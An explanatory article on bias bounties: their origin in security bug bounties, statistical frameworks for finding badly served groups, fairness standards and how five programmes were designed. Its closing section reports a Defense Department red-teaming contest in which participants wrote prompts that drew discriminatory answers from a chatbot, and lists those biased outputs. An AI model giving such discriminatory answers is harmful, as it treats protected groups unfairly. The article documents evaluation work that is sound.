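# Bias bounties: paying outsiders to find groups on which a machine-learning model performs poorly

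## What a bias bounty is and what an average error hides

A bias bounty is a competition or standing programme in which an organiser rewards outside people or teams, called participants, for showing that a machine-learning model treats or serves some group badly. In *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) searched for programmes that pay outsiders to report bias and found five. American organisations launched all five between 2021 and 2024, as contests with a closing date and prize pools of $7,000 to $24,000.

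### The bug bounties it copies

The idea comes from software security, where a company running a bug bounty pays outsiders to find and report flaws in its software. Netscape, which made an early web browser, announced a bug bounty in October 1995, and its rules had most of the parts that later programmes use. *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), a sardonic post to the cypherpunks mailing list, quotes the rules at length. Netscape would pay $1,000 for a security bug that nobody had found before, that Netscape could reproduce, and that was severe "as defined by Netscape". People who reported other kinds of severe bugs entered a draw for mugs and polo shirts. The poster doubted that Netscape's marketing department would agree with anyone else about what counted as a security bug. A company spokeswoman told the Associated Press that Netscape would have the final say, according to *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*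 in The Spokesman-Review.

Bug bounties have since become a large business. Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for a single exceptional finding, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The largest prize pool in the survey by Kucenko and colleagues is about a seventh of OpenAI's maximum, and all its winners share it.

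Netscape's conditions do not all apply equally well to bias. Novelty is easy enough to require, but reproduction is harder, at least where the model predicts something that has a right answer. Anyone can confirm a security flaw by repeating the steps once and getting into the system. A single wrong prediction can be reproduced just as reliably, but it proves almost nothing about bias because every useful model makes some mistakes. A finding about bias is usually a claim about the rate of mistakes over many people, so reproducing it takes data and some arithmetic. Severity is harder still to judge, since organisers and participants may not agree on what bias is.

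### Two proposals from 2018

The idea goes back to two articles published within three months of each other. Amit Elazari Bar On, then a doctoral candidate in law at Berkeley, wrote the earlier one, *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*, for Vice; the security company Cyware (2018) listed it among its news items on 4 May 2018. Elazari Bar On began with the legal risk to researchers who audit algorithms from outside. They often have to set up fake user accounts or collect web pages in bulk, which exposed them to liability under US anti-hacking law. Security researchers faced the same law, but companies in their field had found a way round it by contract, paying outsiders for reports and generally not suing them.

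She proposed the same arrangement for "bias bugs" and called it the Algorithmic Bug Bounty. It would be open to ordinary users as well as professional auditors, following the open-source maxim that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow. She did not expect it soon, because laws would have to change, smaller firms would need platforms to run such programmes for them, and it would take years before a bias bug cost a company as much as a massive data breach. Early programmes might pay nothing or admit only a handful of invited researchers. That August she presented the proposal to security researchers at a USENIX meeting, under the title *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty* (2018).

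In *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*, posted on 1 August 2018, Rubinovitz began with a pattern seen in the press. A company deploys a biased system, a journalist or user exposes it, and the people it harmed may get an apology or a fix. Rubinovitz thought large companies could reward whoever found the bias through the channels they already had for paying security researchers. Rubinovitz also considered whether the reporting form should be inside the application or on a separate page, and whether governments might mandate bounties, most easily for the software they use themselves. Two likely obstacles were a large number of false reports and companies' reluctance to hire staff to sort them.

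Rubinovitz and Elazari Bar On disagree about who decides what bias is. Rubinovitz assumed that the company would decide, in line with the values it wants the market to associate with it, which is also Netscape's rule. Elazari Bar On wanted a market "free from capture and corporate corruption", though she did not say who would rule on a disputed report. Rubinovitz's version is much easier to start, but it lets a company exclude an awkward finding by defining it as out of scope.

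Elazari Bar On's slow timetable has proved more accurate than the hope that big companies would volunteer. Researchers from Google Brain, Intel, OpenAI and elsewhere proposed bias bounties again in a paper that Silicon Republic covered in *Experts suggest ‘bias bounties’ could improve AI ethics* (2020). Some companies extended their existing programmes. The Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group, gives the example of Rockstar Games, which accepted reports of systematic errors in the algorithm that flags cheating players. But when Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, Twitter was still the only company that had held a bias bounty on one of its own AI tools.

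### Errors, groups and averages

A trained model is a program that makes predictions using a rule fitted to past examples. For example, a model might use a person's census answers to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The answers, such as age, occupation and hours worked, are the features, and together they form the input. The label is the true value of what the model predicts, which the organiser knows for the people in its data. A loss is a number that scores one prediction against its label. For yes-or-no predictions, the simplest loss is 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong. The overall error is the average loss over everyone in the data, which with this loss is the share of people the model gets wrong.

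Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, define a group *g* as any rule that takes an input and returns 1 if the person belongs and 0 if not. "Over 65" is such a rule, and so is a long formula over twenty features. The group weight, written μ, is the share of the population for whom the rule returns 1. The group error is the model's average loss on those people.

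Suppose the income model is wrong about 500 of 10,000 people, an overall error rate of 5%, and 80 of those errors fall in a group of 200 people.

| | People | Wrong predictions | Error | Error if the group's is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 200 | 80 | 40% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 420 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 4.6% |

Halving the error rate in this group of 200 people spares 40 of them a wrong prediction, but lowers the overall error rate only from 5.0% to 4.6%.

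The general rule behind the table is that overall error is the weighted sum of the group errors, provided that the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone:

overall error = μ₁ × error₁ + μ₂ × error₂ + … + μₖ × errorₖ

Here that gives 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.043, or 0.8 percentage points from the group and 4.2 from everyone else. Any change in a group's error therefore changes the overall error by that amount times the group's weight. If a group has a weight of 0.02, reducing its error by 20 points reduces the overall error by 0.4 points.

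This matters when developers choose what to work on. Cutting the error rate for the other 9,800 people by a tenth, from 4.3% to 3.9%, removes 42 mistakes, while halving the group's error rate removes 40. The first change lowers the overall error slightly more, but leaves the model wrong about two in five members of the group. In the extreme case, a model with an overall error of 5% could be wrong about all 500 members of a group and right about the other 9,500 people.

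Overall error is still a useful statistic because it measures how often the model will be wrong about a person drawn at random from the population. But a member of the group who wants to know how far to trust the model needs the group's error rate of 40%. That rate does not by itself show that the developers did anything badly, since some people's incomes may be hard for any model to predict from a census form.

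If groups overlap, a sum over them counts some people more than once. For example, a sum that includes both women and people over 65 counts women over 65 twice. Each person belongs to many groups, so the groups that participants submit will often overlap.

### Groups that nobody listed

An organisation can compute the error separately for men and women, for each racial category and for each age band. This is worth doing, and it works for the groups on the list. Suppose that the 200 people in the example are all women, that half the 10,000 are women, and that the remaining mistakes are spread evenly among everyone else. The error is then 5.7% for women and 4.3% for men. An auditor who compares the sexes would see a gap of 1.4 points, but not the 40% error among the 200 women.

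A longer list helps only up to a point. Ten yes-or-no features can define 3¹⁰, or 59,049, groups, because each feature can be set to yes, set to no, or ignored. Twenty features can define almost 3.5 billion. Most of these groups contain very few people in any test, so their error rates are rough estimates. A test on 1,000 people would include only about 20 members of the group in the example. The list also can't include groups defined by features that nobody recorded.

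Kucenko and colleagues recount that the municipality of Rotterdam used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud, which led to investigations of young single mothers with limited Dutch in particular. Some of them wrongly had their benefits cut. This group is defined by sex, age, family status and language together, so an audit that checked each attribute separately could show only four modest gaps.

An internal audit can overlook groups, and Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that developers also cannot foresee every use of a model. Their example is a face recognition system that its developers built and tested on well-lit, front-facing pictures. A customer then runs it in worse conditions, where its performance drops overall and on particular groups. The customer's staff and the people in front of the camera can notice this before the developer does.

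There is some evidence that asking outsiders helps. In 2020, Twitter's users raised concerns about racial bias in the tool that cropped their pictures, and the company did its own analysis afterwards. Kara Sprague, who runs the bug bounty platform HackerOne, makes a similar argument about security in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026). She says the benefit of having many researchers has always been their different perspectives, and that adding more AI models does not necessarily bring the same variety, especially when their makers trained them on similar data. She has a commercial interest in this argument, because HackerOne sells access to such researchers. Still, the argument is stronger for bias than for security, because people can learn from their own experience that a model fails people like them. Proving it to an organiser usually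 takes more evidence than that.

Free search over groups also lets participants submit groups that only look badly served. A participant who can see which 500 predictions were wrong can write a rule that picks out exactly those 500 people. The error in that "group" is 100%, but the rule doesn't help predict whether the model will be wrong about the next person. Globus-Harris and colleagues call this cherry-picking. To guard against it, the organiser keeps some labelled examples from participants and uses this held-out data only to test what they submit. A rule fitted to old mistakes will pick out hardly anyone in the new data, or people for whom the model is about as accurate as it is for everyone else, while the error will stay high if the rule describes a group that the model serves badly.

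### Judges and automatic tests

"Bias bounty" here covers two kinds of scheme, which differ in how organisers evaluate submissions. In a judged bounty, such as Twitter's in 2021, participants write reports that describe a harm and give evidence for it, and a panel of people scores them. In an automatically tested bounty, participants submit something a program can run. In the scheme of Globus-Harris and colleagues, they submit a rule that defines a group and a model that predicts better for that group, and the organiser's software checks the claim on held-out data.

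Judges can consider nearly anything, including output that demeans people or repeats a stereotype about them, even when there is no label to count mistakes against. An automatic test can detect only errors on labelled data, and Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their own target is "a narrow form of technical bias". But automatic testing is faster, and a program that tests submissions could run for years alongside a model in daily use, whereas Twitter's event took a good deal of labour over a single week.

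Reading reports has become more work since Rubinovitz named false reports as a likely problem. Rubinovitz thought companies that build content-ranking software for a living could reasonably be expected to sort them. In October 2026, Garland reported in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that Google had suspended its paid bounty for open-source software because of the number of AI-generated reports, many of them about flaws that did not exist. Google plans to reorganise the programme and give an update early in 2027. A judged bias bounty is vulnerable to the same problem, perhaps more so, because a plausible paragraph about unfairness is easier to produce than a plausible exploit. Software that tests each submission against held-out data can reject baseless ones with little computation.

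One event can also use both methods. In its first challenge, Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs bias bounties, had its staff grade the beginners' entries. Advanced entrants built models, which the nonprofit scored on a held-out dataset.

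## Deciding what counts as a finding

An organiser has to decide what it will pay for before it can judge submissions. It could reward single wrong predictions, groups on which the model's error is high, gaps in error between groups, or groups on which some other model would have lower error. Participants look for whatever earns a prize, so an organiser that chooses poorly may spend its prize money on problems it can't fix.

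### Single wrong predictions

In November 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, offered $100 for each accepted false positive, meaning a human-written text that version 5.0 of its detector labels as AI. The text must be at least 300 words long and already published, the participant must show that a person wrote it, and the detector must rate it as 75% AI or more. Machine translations, repeated phrases and other trick passages do not count. A separate prize of $1,000 goes to the first person to find a false positive of at least 750 words from 2020 or earlier.

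An offer like this is easy to run because participants need no statistics and the company can check most claims quickly. Every case gives the developers something to debug, and even one mistake can seriously harm the writer. But the cases do not show how often the detector is wrong. GPTZero puts its false-positive rate below 1 in 50,000 essay-length texts. If the rate were exactly 1 in 50,000, someone who ran a million suitable human texts through the detector would find about 20 false positives and could collect $2,000 without having shown that the company's figure was wrong. One example can disprove a claim of no errors, but to test a claimed rate, the organiser also needs to know how many texts people tried.

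Hand-picked cases are an even worse guide to bias. If people mostly check books by Black authors, most of the false positives they find will be in books by Black authors, even if the detector is equally accurate for everyone. All the authors accused of using AI in a run of literary prize scandals in 2026 were nonwhite, and some experts asked who decides which texts to check. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) describes one of them, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, whose story won the Caine Prize. The Atlantic questioned the story after Pangram, a rival detector, flagged almost all of it as AI-generated. Kundizeza denies using AI, and the prize's organisers let the award stand after examining drafts and timestamps for a month. A handful of publicised accusations cannot show whether the software, the people choosing which texts to check, or both are biased.

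Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, took a better approach by running detectors on many books by African and diaspora authors. According to GPTZero's summary, the 187 books date from 2000 to 2026. Pangram rated one of them above 1% AI, and GPTZero's detector rated all of them 0.0%. This is decent evidence against a large bias towards flagging these authors, but much weaker evidence against a small one. Even if the 187 books were a random sample, finding no false positives would still be compatible with an actual false positive rate of about 1.6%, which is 800 times the rate that the company claims.

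A more precise estimate requires testing a large sample and counting both false positives and missed AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) did this for four detectors. Only Pangram kept its false-positive rate at or below 0.5% without becoming worse at catching AI text. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) points out why both error rates are necessary: a detector that labels every text human has no false positives. An organiser that pays only for false positives could reduce its bill by making the detector flag fewer texts.

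### High error and gaps in error

An organiser could instead pay for the group with the highest error, or for the largest gap between a group's error and the overall error. Either rule would at least require participants to show an error rate. But some groups have high error because the task is hard. Globus-Harris and colleagues give the example of face recognition on pictures of covered faces. A participant who submits these pictures as a group has found a high error rate, but perhaps not one that a developer could reduce.

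Suppose a model classifies images, and two groups each make up 5% of them. The model misclassifies 30% of the first group, which consists of blurry images, and even the best possible model would misclassify 29%. It misclassifies 12% of the second group, where the best possible model would misclassify only 4%.

| | Current error | Unavoidable error | Avoidable error | Mistakes per 10,000 images | Avoidable mistakes |
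|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry images | 30% | 29% | 1 point | 150 | 5 |
| The other group | 12% | 4% | 8 points | 60 | 40 |

Ranking by raw error puts the blurry images first by a wide margin. Ranking by the gap from the overall error does the same, since it subtracts the same number from both groups. But improving the model on the blurry images could prevent at most 5 mistakes in every 10,000 images, compared with 40 for the other group.

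The organiser, however, does not know that the unavoidable error is 29%. *FairTree* (2026) describes a method that offers a partial diagnosis. It searches for groups on which a model performs badly and splits each disparity into bias and variance components. A large bias component, meaning errors that lean in one direction, suggests that a correction would help. A large variance component is harder to interpret, because it could come from blur or from a model that ignores a useful feature.

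### A group and a better model

Globus-Harris and colleagues ask the participant to show that some of the model's error on a group is avoidable. Each submission is a pair (g, h), where g is the rule that defines the group and h is a model with lower error on that group than the current model, f. The lower error shows that f's error there could have been reduced.

This deals with the blurry images without anyone having to know the 29%. A participant who submits them must also supply a model that classifies them better, and no model can improve on f there by more than one point. The improvement a participant demonstrates is the minimum amount of error that was avoidable. For instance, if a model reduces the other group's error from 12% to 6%, then at least six points were avoidable, though the true figure is eight.

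The proposed model only has to work on its group and may be useless for everyone else. *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (Rothblum and Yona, 2021) shows why this matters with an example in which a model must separate two kinds of cases with a straight line (or, with more features, a flat surface). Each of two groups of people has a line that makes very few mistakes on it, but that line does badly on the other group. If one group is much smaller, a developer who minimises overall error may pick the line that suits the larger one. Rothblum and Yona's standard rules this out by requiring a model to be nearly as good for every listed group as the best model for that group in some comparison class.

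They warn that a decision-maker who wanted to discriminate could weaken the standard by choosing comparison models that all perform poorly on a particular group. A bias bounty makes this harder because participants submit their own models.

However, the requirement to supply h excludes people who can show that a model often fails people like them but can't train a better one. They would have to find a technical partner or enter a judged bounty instead.

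### The Bayes optimal model and certificates of sub-optimality

The best possible model in the example is called Bayes optimal. For every input, such a model makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss given the available features. Suppose that 70% of the people who give one exact set of census answers earn more than $50,000. The best yes-or-no prediction for all of them is yes, which will be wrong for 30%. That error is unavoidable for any model that uses only those answers, because it receives the same input for each of these people. A model that predicted no for them would be wrong for 70%, and 40 percentage points of that error would be avoidable.

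Globus-Harris and colleagues call a pair (g, h) a certificate of sub-optimality for f if h does better than f on the group. Write L(f, g) for the error of f on group g. The pair is a (μ, Δ)-certificate, for some μ and Δ above zero, if it meets two conditions:

- the group makes up at least a share μ of the population;
- L(f, g) − L(h, g) ≥ Δ, so that h reduces the group's error by at least Δ.

Such a certificate exists exactly when f is not Bayes optimal. If f is Bayes optimal, it makes the best prediction for every input. A group's error is an average over its inputs, so no other model can beat f on any group. If f is not Bayes optimal, a different prediction would have a lower expected loss for some share of the population. Let g pick out those people and let h be the Bayes optimal model. Since h does better than f on g, the pair (g, h) is a certificate.

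A Bayes optimal model therefore has the lowest possible error for every group at once, so in principle, removing avoidable error from one group never has to make predictions worse for another. In practice, the organiser has to update the model carefully when groups overlap. The argument relies on the Bayes optimal model, which nobody has, so it proves only that a certificate exists. Participants may fail to find one even when the model is far from optimal.

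Theorem 8 in the same paper turns this into a measurement. Take any collection of pairs (g, h), such as all those that participants could come up with, and some small tolerance ε. The model f is approximately Bayes optimal for that collection if every pair satisfies

L(f, g) ≤ L(h, g) + ε / μ(g)

where μ(g) is the weight of the group. Moving L(h, g) to the left and multiplying by μ(g) gives μΔ ≤ ε, where Δ is the improvement that h makes. So f misses this standard exactly when the collection contains a certificate whose product μΔ is larger than ε. The largest μΔ in the collection shows how far f is from the best that those pairs could achieve.

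Since μΔ is the group's weight times the change in its error, it equals the amount by which the overall error would fall if h replaced the model on that group. With the best possible h, μΔ is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for the blurry images and 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 for the other group. These values correspond to the 5 and 40 avoidable mistakes per 10,000 images, so μΔ ranks the groups correctly. An organiser must estimate μΔ from a limited sample, so it also needs a statistical test before it pays.

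Measuring findings by μΔ is awkward because a bias bounty is supposed to find problems that the overall error hides, and μΔ is a change in the overall error. If the second group made up only 0.5% of the images, its μΔ would be 0.0004, and it would rank below the blurry images even though the avoidable error on the group would still be eight points. The tolerance ε also allows larger shortfalls on smaller groups. With ε set at 0.001, f may fall short by 2 points on a group with a weight of 0.05 and by 20 points on a group with a weight of 0.005.

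Globus-Harris and colleagues argue that some allowance of this sort is justified because a finite sample gives less certainty about small groups. They also mention the alternative of applying the same tolerance to every group above a minimum weight and guaranteeing nothing for smaller ones. An organiser that cares most about how badly the model treats each person could adopt this version and rank findings by Δ. The product is better for an organiser that wants to remove as many mistakes as possible.

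### Equal error across groups

Paying people to find gaps in accuracy between groups makes sense if fairness means that a model should be equally accurate for every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives the best-known defence of a standard of this kind. Its main criterion, equalized odds, compares groups on each type of mistake separately. In lending, it requires a lender to approve the same share of each group among people who would repay a loan, and likewise among people who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to those who would repay.

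A single error rate doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. Two groups might both have a 10% error rate, with most of the mistakes in one being refusals of people who would have repaid and most of those in the other being loans to people who default. Certificates can't simply use false-positive and false-negative rates instead. Rothblum and Yona describe an earlier result by Blum and Lykouris that if the loss is the average of a group's false-positive and false-negative rates, there may be no single model that does as well on every group as the best available model for that group. This is because the amount one mistake adds to a group's false-positive rate depends on how many actual negatives the group contains, so the best prediction for a person can depend on which group they are counted in. An organiser can partly address the problem by choosing a loss that penalises one kind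 of mistake more heavily.

Hardt and colleagues also make an argument about incentives, which is harder to answer. When a lender has poor information about a group, its wrong decisions ordinarily harm the people in that group. Requiring equal rates shifts the burden to the lender, whose profits suffer until it collects better features or more data. A bounty for avoidable error doesn't create this pressure, since a lender that records almost nothing useful about a group could pass with no findings against it, because nobody can do better with what it recorded.

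The main objection is that the quickest way to equalise error may be to make the model worse. In the image example, the error on blurry images can't fall below 29%, so equal error would mean raising the other group's error from 12% to at least 29%. That adds at least 85 mistakes among the other group's 500 images and does nothing for the blurry ones. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home, where most or all of the families may be disadvantaged. Worse predictions for some of these families would not take anything from the privileged. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) notes an exception, when the Bayes optimal error is the same for every group. That case is unusual. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), models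 that do as well as possible for every group generally still perform unequally, because the groups' data differ.

So a gap doesn't prove that the developers made a mistake, and an organiser shouldn't pay for a gap as if it did. The argument about incentives still holds, since it is meant to get the lender to close the gap by gathering better data. But it is an argument for a regulator, or for a rule about when to deploy a model, because a participant in a bounty can't gather the missing data for the lender.

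### Lowest error for the worst-off group

Paying people to find the group with the highest error fits a different standard, minimax fairness, under which the best model is the one whose highest group error is lowest. Diana and colleagues show that no group has a higher error under this model than under one with equal error on every group. If the equal-error model is wrong 20% of the time, the minimax model's worst group has an error of at most 20%, so every other group does too. The moral argument for minimax fairness is that help should go first to the people the model serves worst, whether or not anyone is to blame, since a person whose picture is blurry still faces a 30% chance of a wrong answer.

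The blurry images also cause trouble for the minimax standard, which is met once their error falls from 30% to 29%, even if the other group's error stays at 12%. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* proposes then minimising the second-highest error, then the third and so on, which would eventually reach the other group. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes the general problem that one very noisy group can dominate the maximum, so that training largely neglects the rest.

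Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, quantify this in a constructed example with two models and two groups, one without noise and one with a lot of it. The model with the lower worst-group error leaves one group with 0.21 of avoidable error, which they call regret. Choosing the model with the lower worst-group regret instead reduces that figure to 0.03. However, they also describe a scenario in which the model with the lower worst-case error is arguably the right choice.

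Avoidable error is the best of these standards for deciding what to pay, because each accepted finding comes with evidence that an improvement is possible. Raw group error matters more for deciding whether to use the model at all. If even the best model is wrong about 29% of blurry images, it may be sensible to send those images to a person. The organiser should publish group errors along with its certificates, because the certificates alone would not warn users about errors like these.

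### Missing people, missing features and biased labels

"Avoidable" here means avoidable with the data that the organiser has. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the organiser may have failed to sample representative members of a group. The model may then look accurate for that group and still fail most of its members. The held-out data usually come from the same source, so they share the defect. If a group is missing altogether, its weight in the data is zero and so is μΔ, however badly the model would perform on its members. Participants may well have better data, but Balakrishnan (2022) notes in *Beyond the Frontier* that the scheme gives them no way to use it as evidence. The organiser has no held-out examples from the new source to check the claim against.

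The organiser may also not have recorded the features that matter for a group. The 29% error on blurry images is unavoidable only for a model that has to work from those images, and a better camera might remove most of it. Balakrishnan also observes that photographs aren't labelled with the person's race, so a participant may have no rule g that picks out the people concerned. Rothblum and Yona point out that someone could exploit this by deleting the features that define a group. Letting participants bring their own models doesn't protect against that.

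Biased labels are a deeper problem, because they affect what counts as a mistake. Balakrishnan gives the example of Amazon's experimental hiring software, which Amazon trained on applications from people it later hired. Most of its engineers were men, and the software learned to repeat the bias against women. A Bayes optimal model for such labels would reproduce the old decisions as closely as possible. If a participant submitted women as the group, along with a model that assessed them fairly, that model would disagree with the labels more often than the current one. Its Δ would therefore be negative, and an automatic test would reject it.

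The rival standards have the same problem, because equal-error and worst-group measures count mistakes against the same labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows how wrong the result can be in image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. The study measured models' performance against corrupted labels and also against clean labels, which a real organiser would not have. On a dataset of celebrity faces, as corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the corrupted labels showed the gap between groups shrinking from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. An organiser with only the corrupted labels would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer.

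### Persistent error as a guide to collecting data

Globus-Harris and colleagues reply that a bounty can at least show where the organiser needs better data. If a group's error remains high after many people have tried to reduce it, the training method is probably not to blame, and the organiser should try to represent that group better in its data.

This is a good answer for some missing features. Suppose fifty teams try to reduce the error on blurry images and none gets below 29%. Buying better cameras then looks more promising than training another model, but the organiser can't be sure. The remaining error might come from a feature that the organiser could record or from chance that no feature would predict, or all fifty teams might have missed a better model. According to the paper, a search can end with a model that is not close to Bayes optimal but for which nobody can find a certificate.

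The reply helps much less with the other problems because it depends on someone noticing a high error. A group with no members in the data has no measured error. Measured error will be low for a group represented only by its easiest cases, and for a group with biased labels if the bias is consistent enough for the model to learn. In these cases the organiser needs evidence from outside its dataset, such as user complaints, a new sample or a second opinion on the labels.

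What persistent error shows also depends on whether participants tried to reduce it. If the reward grows with μΔ, they have little reason to spend a week on a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, so its error may persist because nobody tried. An organiser that wants to use the results to plan data collection should therefore record rejected submissions as well as accepted ones. Forty failed attempts to improve the model on a group are a reason to look for better data about it, but if nobody has tried, a larger prize may be enough.

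## Choosing participants, access and disclosure

After deciding what counts as a finding, an organiser must decide who may look for one, what they may examine and what they may publish afterwards. Researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League set out the options in *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), after interviewing people who run security bounties, including the chief executive of HackerOne. They call each choice a design lever. Some of these choices matter more for bias than for security.

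### Consent, scope and access

A voluntary programme accepts only reports about organisations that have agreed to receive them, while an adversarial one accepts reports about anybody. With consent, participants are safer from legal threats, and whoever receives the report can fix the model. But organisations with the most to hide are the least likely to agree. Testing a chatbot without consent is fairly easy because anyone can type a question into it, but nobody could test a bank's lending model that way without the bank's help. Penn State's *Competition helps expose demographic and cultural biases in generative AI tools* describes a November 2023 contest in which the university's students and staff competed to write prompts that exposed bias in popular generative AI tools.

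A bounty's scope can range from constrained, where only certain systems or problems are eligible, to expansive, where any are. With a narrow scope, participants know what to look for and their reports are easier to compare. A wide scope can bring in reports of problems that the organiser had not thought of, but also more disputes about whether they are really problems.

Access ranges from a closed box, where participants have only what the public has, to an open box, where the organiser also provides code, data or documentation. A closed box requires little from the organiser and protects its trade secrets, but makes it much harder for participants to estimate an error rate. They may be able to test only a few members of a small group, and they also need the right answers for those people, which a public website doesn't supply. Opening the box can compromise privacy, since the labelled examples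 may describe real people who never agreed to let strangers study them.

### Participants and pay

A public programme lets anyone enter, and a private one admits only people the organiser or its agent has approved. Invitations reduce the number of bad reports and make it easier to share confidential data. But if the organiser invites people who resemble its own staff, they will probably think of the same groups as the staff, which defeats much of the purpose of using outsiders.

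Organisers can compensate participants with thanks or other non-monetary rewards, bounties, temporary contracts or permanent jobs. A bounty pays only for a finding that is within scope, and usually only to the first person who reports it. This favours the organiser, because participants risk working for nothing. Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything*, warn that badly designed security bounties can rely on "a global pool of insecure workers" to prop up companies that keep releasing unfinished software. A contract pays for the work even if it finds nothing. That suits the search for badly served groups rather well, because the organiser also learns something from a failed search, which a bounty wouldn't pay for.

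Kucenko and colleagues note that very large rewards can attract more people who investigate superficially and send in false reports, so raising the prize isn't a complete answer.

### Management, duration and disclosure

An organiser can run the programme itself, hand it to a commercial platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, or split the work. A platform already has staff who sort reports, a way of paying people and some experience of settling disputes. However, its customers are the companies whose systems participants test. The Algorithmic Justice League found that this tends to make platforms favour those companies, for instance when deciding whether a report can become public.

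A contest with a closing date is easy to budget for. An ongoing programme can catch problems that appear when the developer updates the model or a customer uses it in a new way, but the organiser needs permanent staff to assess and act on reports.

There are three main disclosure policies. Under delayed full disclosure, participants may publish after a fixed time without asking permission. Under coordinated disclosure, they and the organisation agree on what to publish and when. Under non-disclosure, they may not publish at all. Security companies have a decent argument for delay, because criminals can exploit a flaw that is published before it is patched. The argument is weaker for most findings about bias, because someone who learns that a model often fails people like them can better protect themselves. An exception would be a report explaining which extremist images get past a filter.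 AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) lists a guarantee of some form of public disclosure among the Algorithmic Justice League's main recommendations.

### What five organisers chose

Kucenko and colleagues sorted the five programmes they found by these levers. The table adds what each asked participants to do.

| Organiser | Task | Who could enter | Run by | Access | Publication | Length | Prizes |
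|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Show harms from its image-cropping model | Anyone with a HackerOne account | Twitter and a platform | Open box | After a delay | 1 week | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels faces | No known limits | Itself | Dataset made for the contest | After a delay | 1½ months | $16,000 |
| US Defense Department, 2024 | Write prompts that expose a chatbot's bias | US public | Department and partners | Closed box | Unclear | 1½ months | $24,000 |
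| Bugcrowd, from 2024 | Write prompts that expose bias in a customer's model | Approved researchers | Platform | Customer decides | Unclear | Customer decides | Vary with the bias |
| Humane Intelligence, first three sets, from 2024 | Prompts, classifiers, essays | Mostly anyone | Itself | Datasets | Unclear | 1½–2 months | $9,900–$10,000 a set |

Two of the durations may be overstated. ExecutiveGov (2024) gave the Defense Department's dates as 29 January to 27 February, and Humane Intelligence's *Bias Bounty* page lists one month for its first set. All five organisations are American, but the survey acknowledges that searching only in English may have influenced this result.

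The programmes are also less independent than they appear in the table. The founders of Bias Buccaneers had organised Twitter's contest. Rumman Chowdhury, whose team at Twitter introduced that contest, went on to lead Humane Intelligence. The Defense Department's partners included BiasBounty.AI, the Bias Buccaneers' site. Most of the experience of running these events therefore belongs to a small group of people, so similar choices in different programmes are weak evidence that the choices are good.

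### Bias Buccaneers and the face-labelling contest

Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit, gave participants 15,000 computer-generated pictures of faces, only some of them labelled, and asked them to build a model that assigned each face a skin tone, a perceived gender and an age group. The organisers scored entries on accuracy, on differences in accuracy between the categories, on how random the model's labels were for noisy images, and on the efficiency of the code. The top prize was $6,000, and the best model built without the labels earned $4,000. The sponsors included Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Robust Intelligence, according to an interview with the co-founder Subho Majumdar published by the telecoms company Orange.

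This contest asked entrants to build a new classifier, not to find groups on which an existing model performed poorly. The scoring did penalise a model that was accurate on average but poor for one skin tone. A good face labeller might also help auditors sort unlabelled photographs into groups, the problem that Balakrishnan raised. But their measurements of a model's errors would then depend on another model's estimates of who belongs to which group.

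According to OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties*, the group hoped to hold at least two more bounties in 2023. Kucenko and colleagues found no further contests run by the group and no announcement of the winners. The group's website was down when they looked.

### The Defense Department's chatbot

The Defense Department's contest came closer to the original idea, because participants tested an existing model, an open-source language model that they used through a chat window. They had to imagine plausible military uses and write prompts that drew responses favouring or discriminating against people in a legally protected class, such as an age group, a religion or pregnant women. In an announcement reprinted by MilitarySpot, the department said that participants needed no coding experience.

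Keith Hoodlet, a security professional who won the $9,000 first prize, described the event in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* on his blog, securingdev. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for a second round. Second and third place paid $5,000 and $2,000, and those who got through the first round received $250. The $24,000 pool exactly covers those three prizes and $250 for each of the other 32 qualifiers.

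Hoodlet reported that the model discriminated against pregnant women and often answered superior officers with "yes, sir!". When he asked it to choose among companies' proposals and included details of their chief executives, it regularly chose companies led by men with traditionally Anglo-Saxon names. It assigned women to human resources work and men to software work. It favored young men for medical research even when the prompt told it to choose a diverse group.

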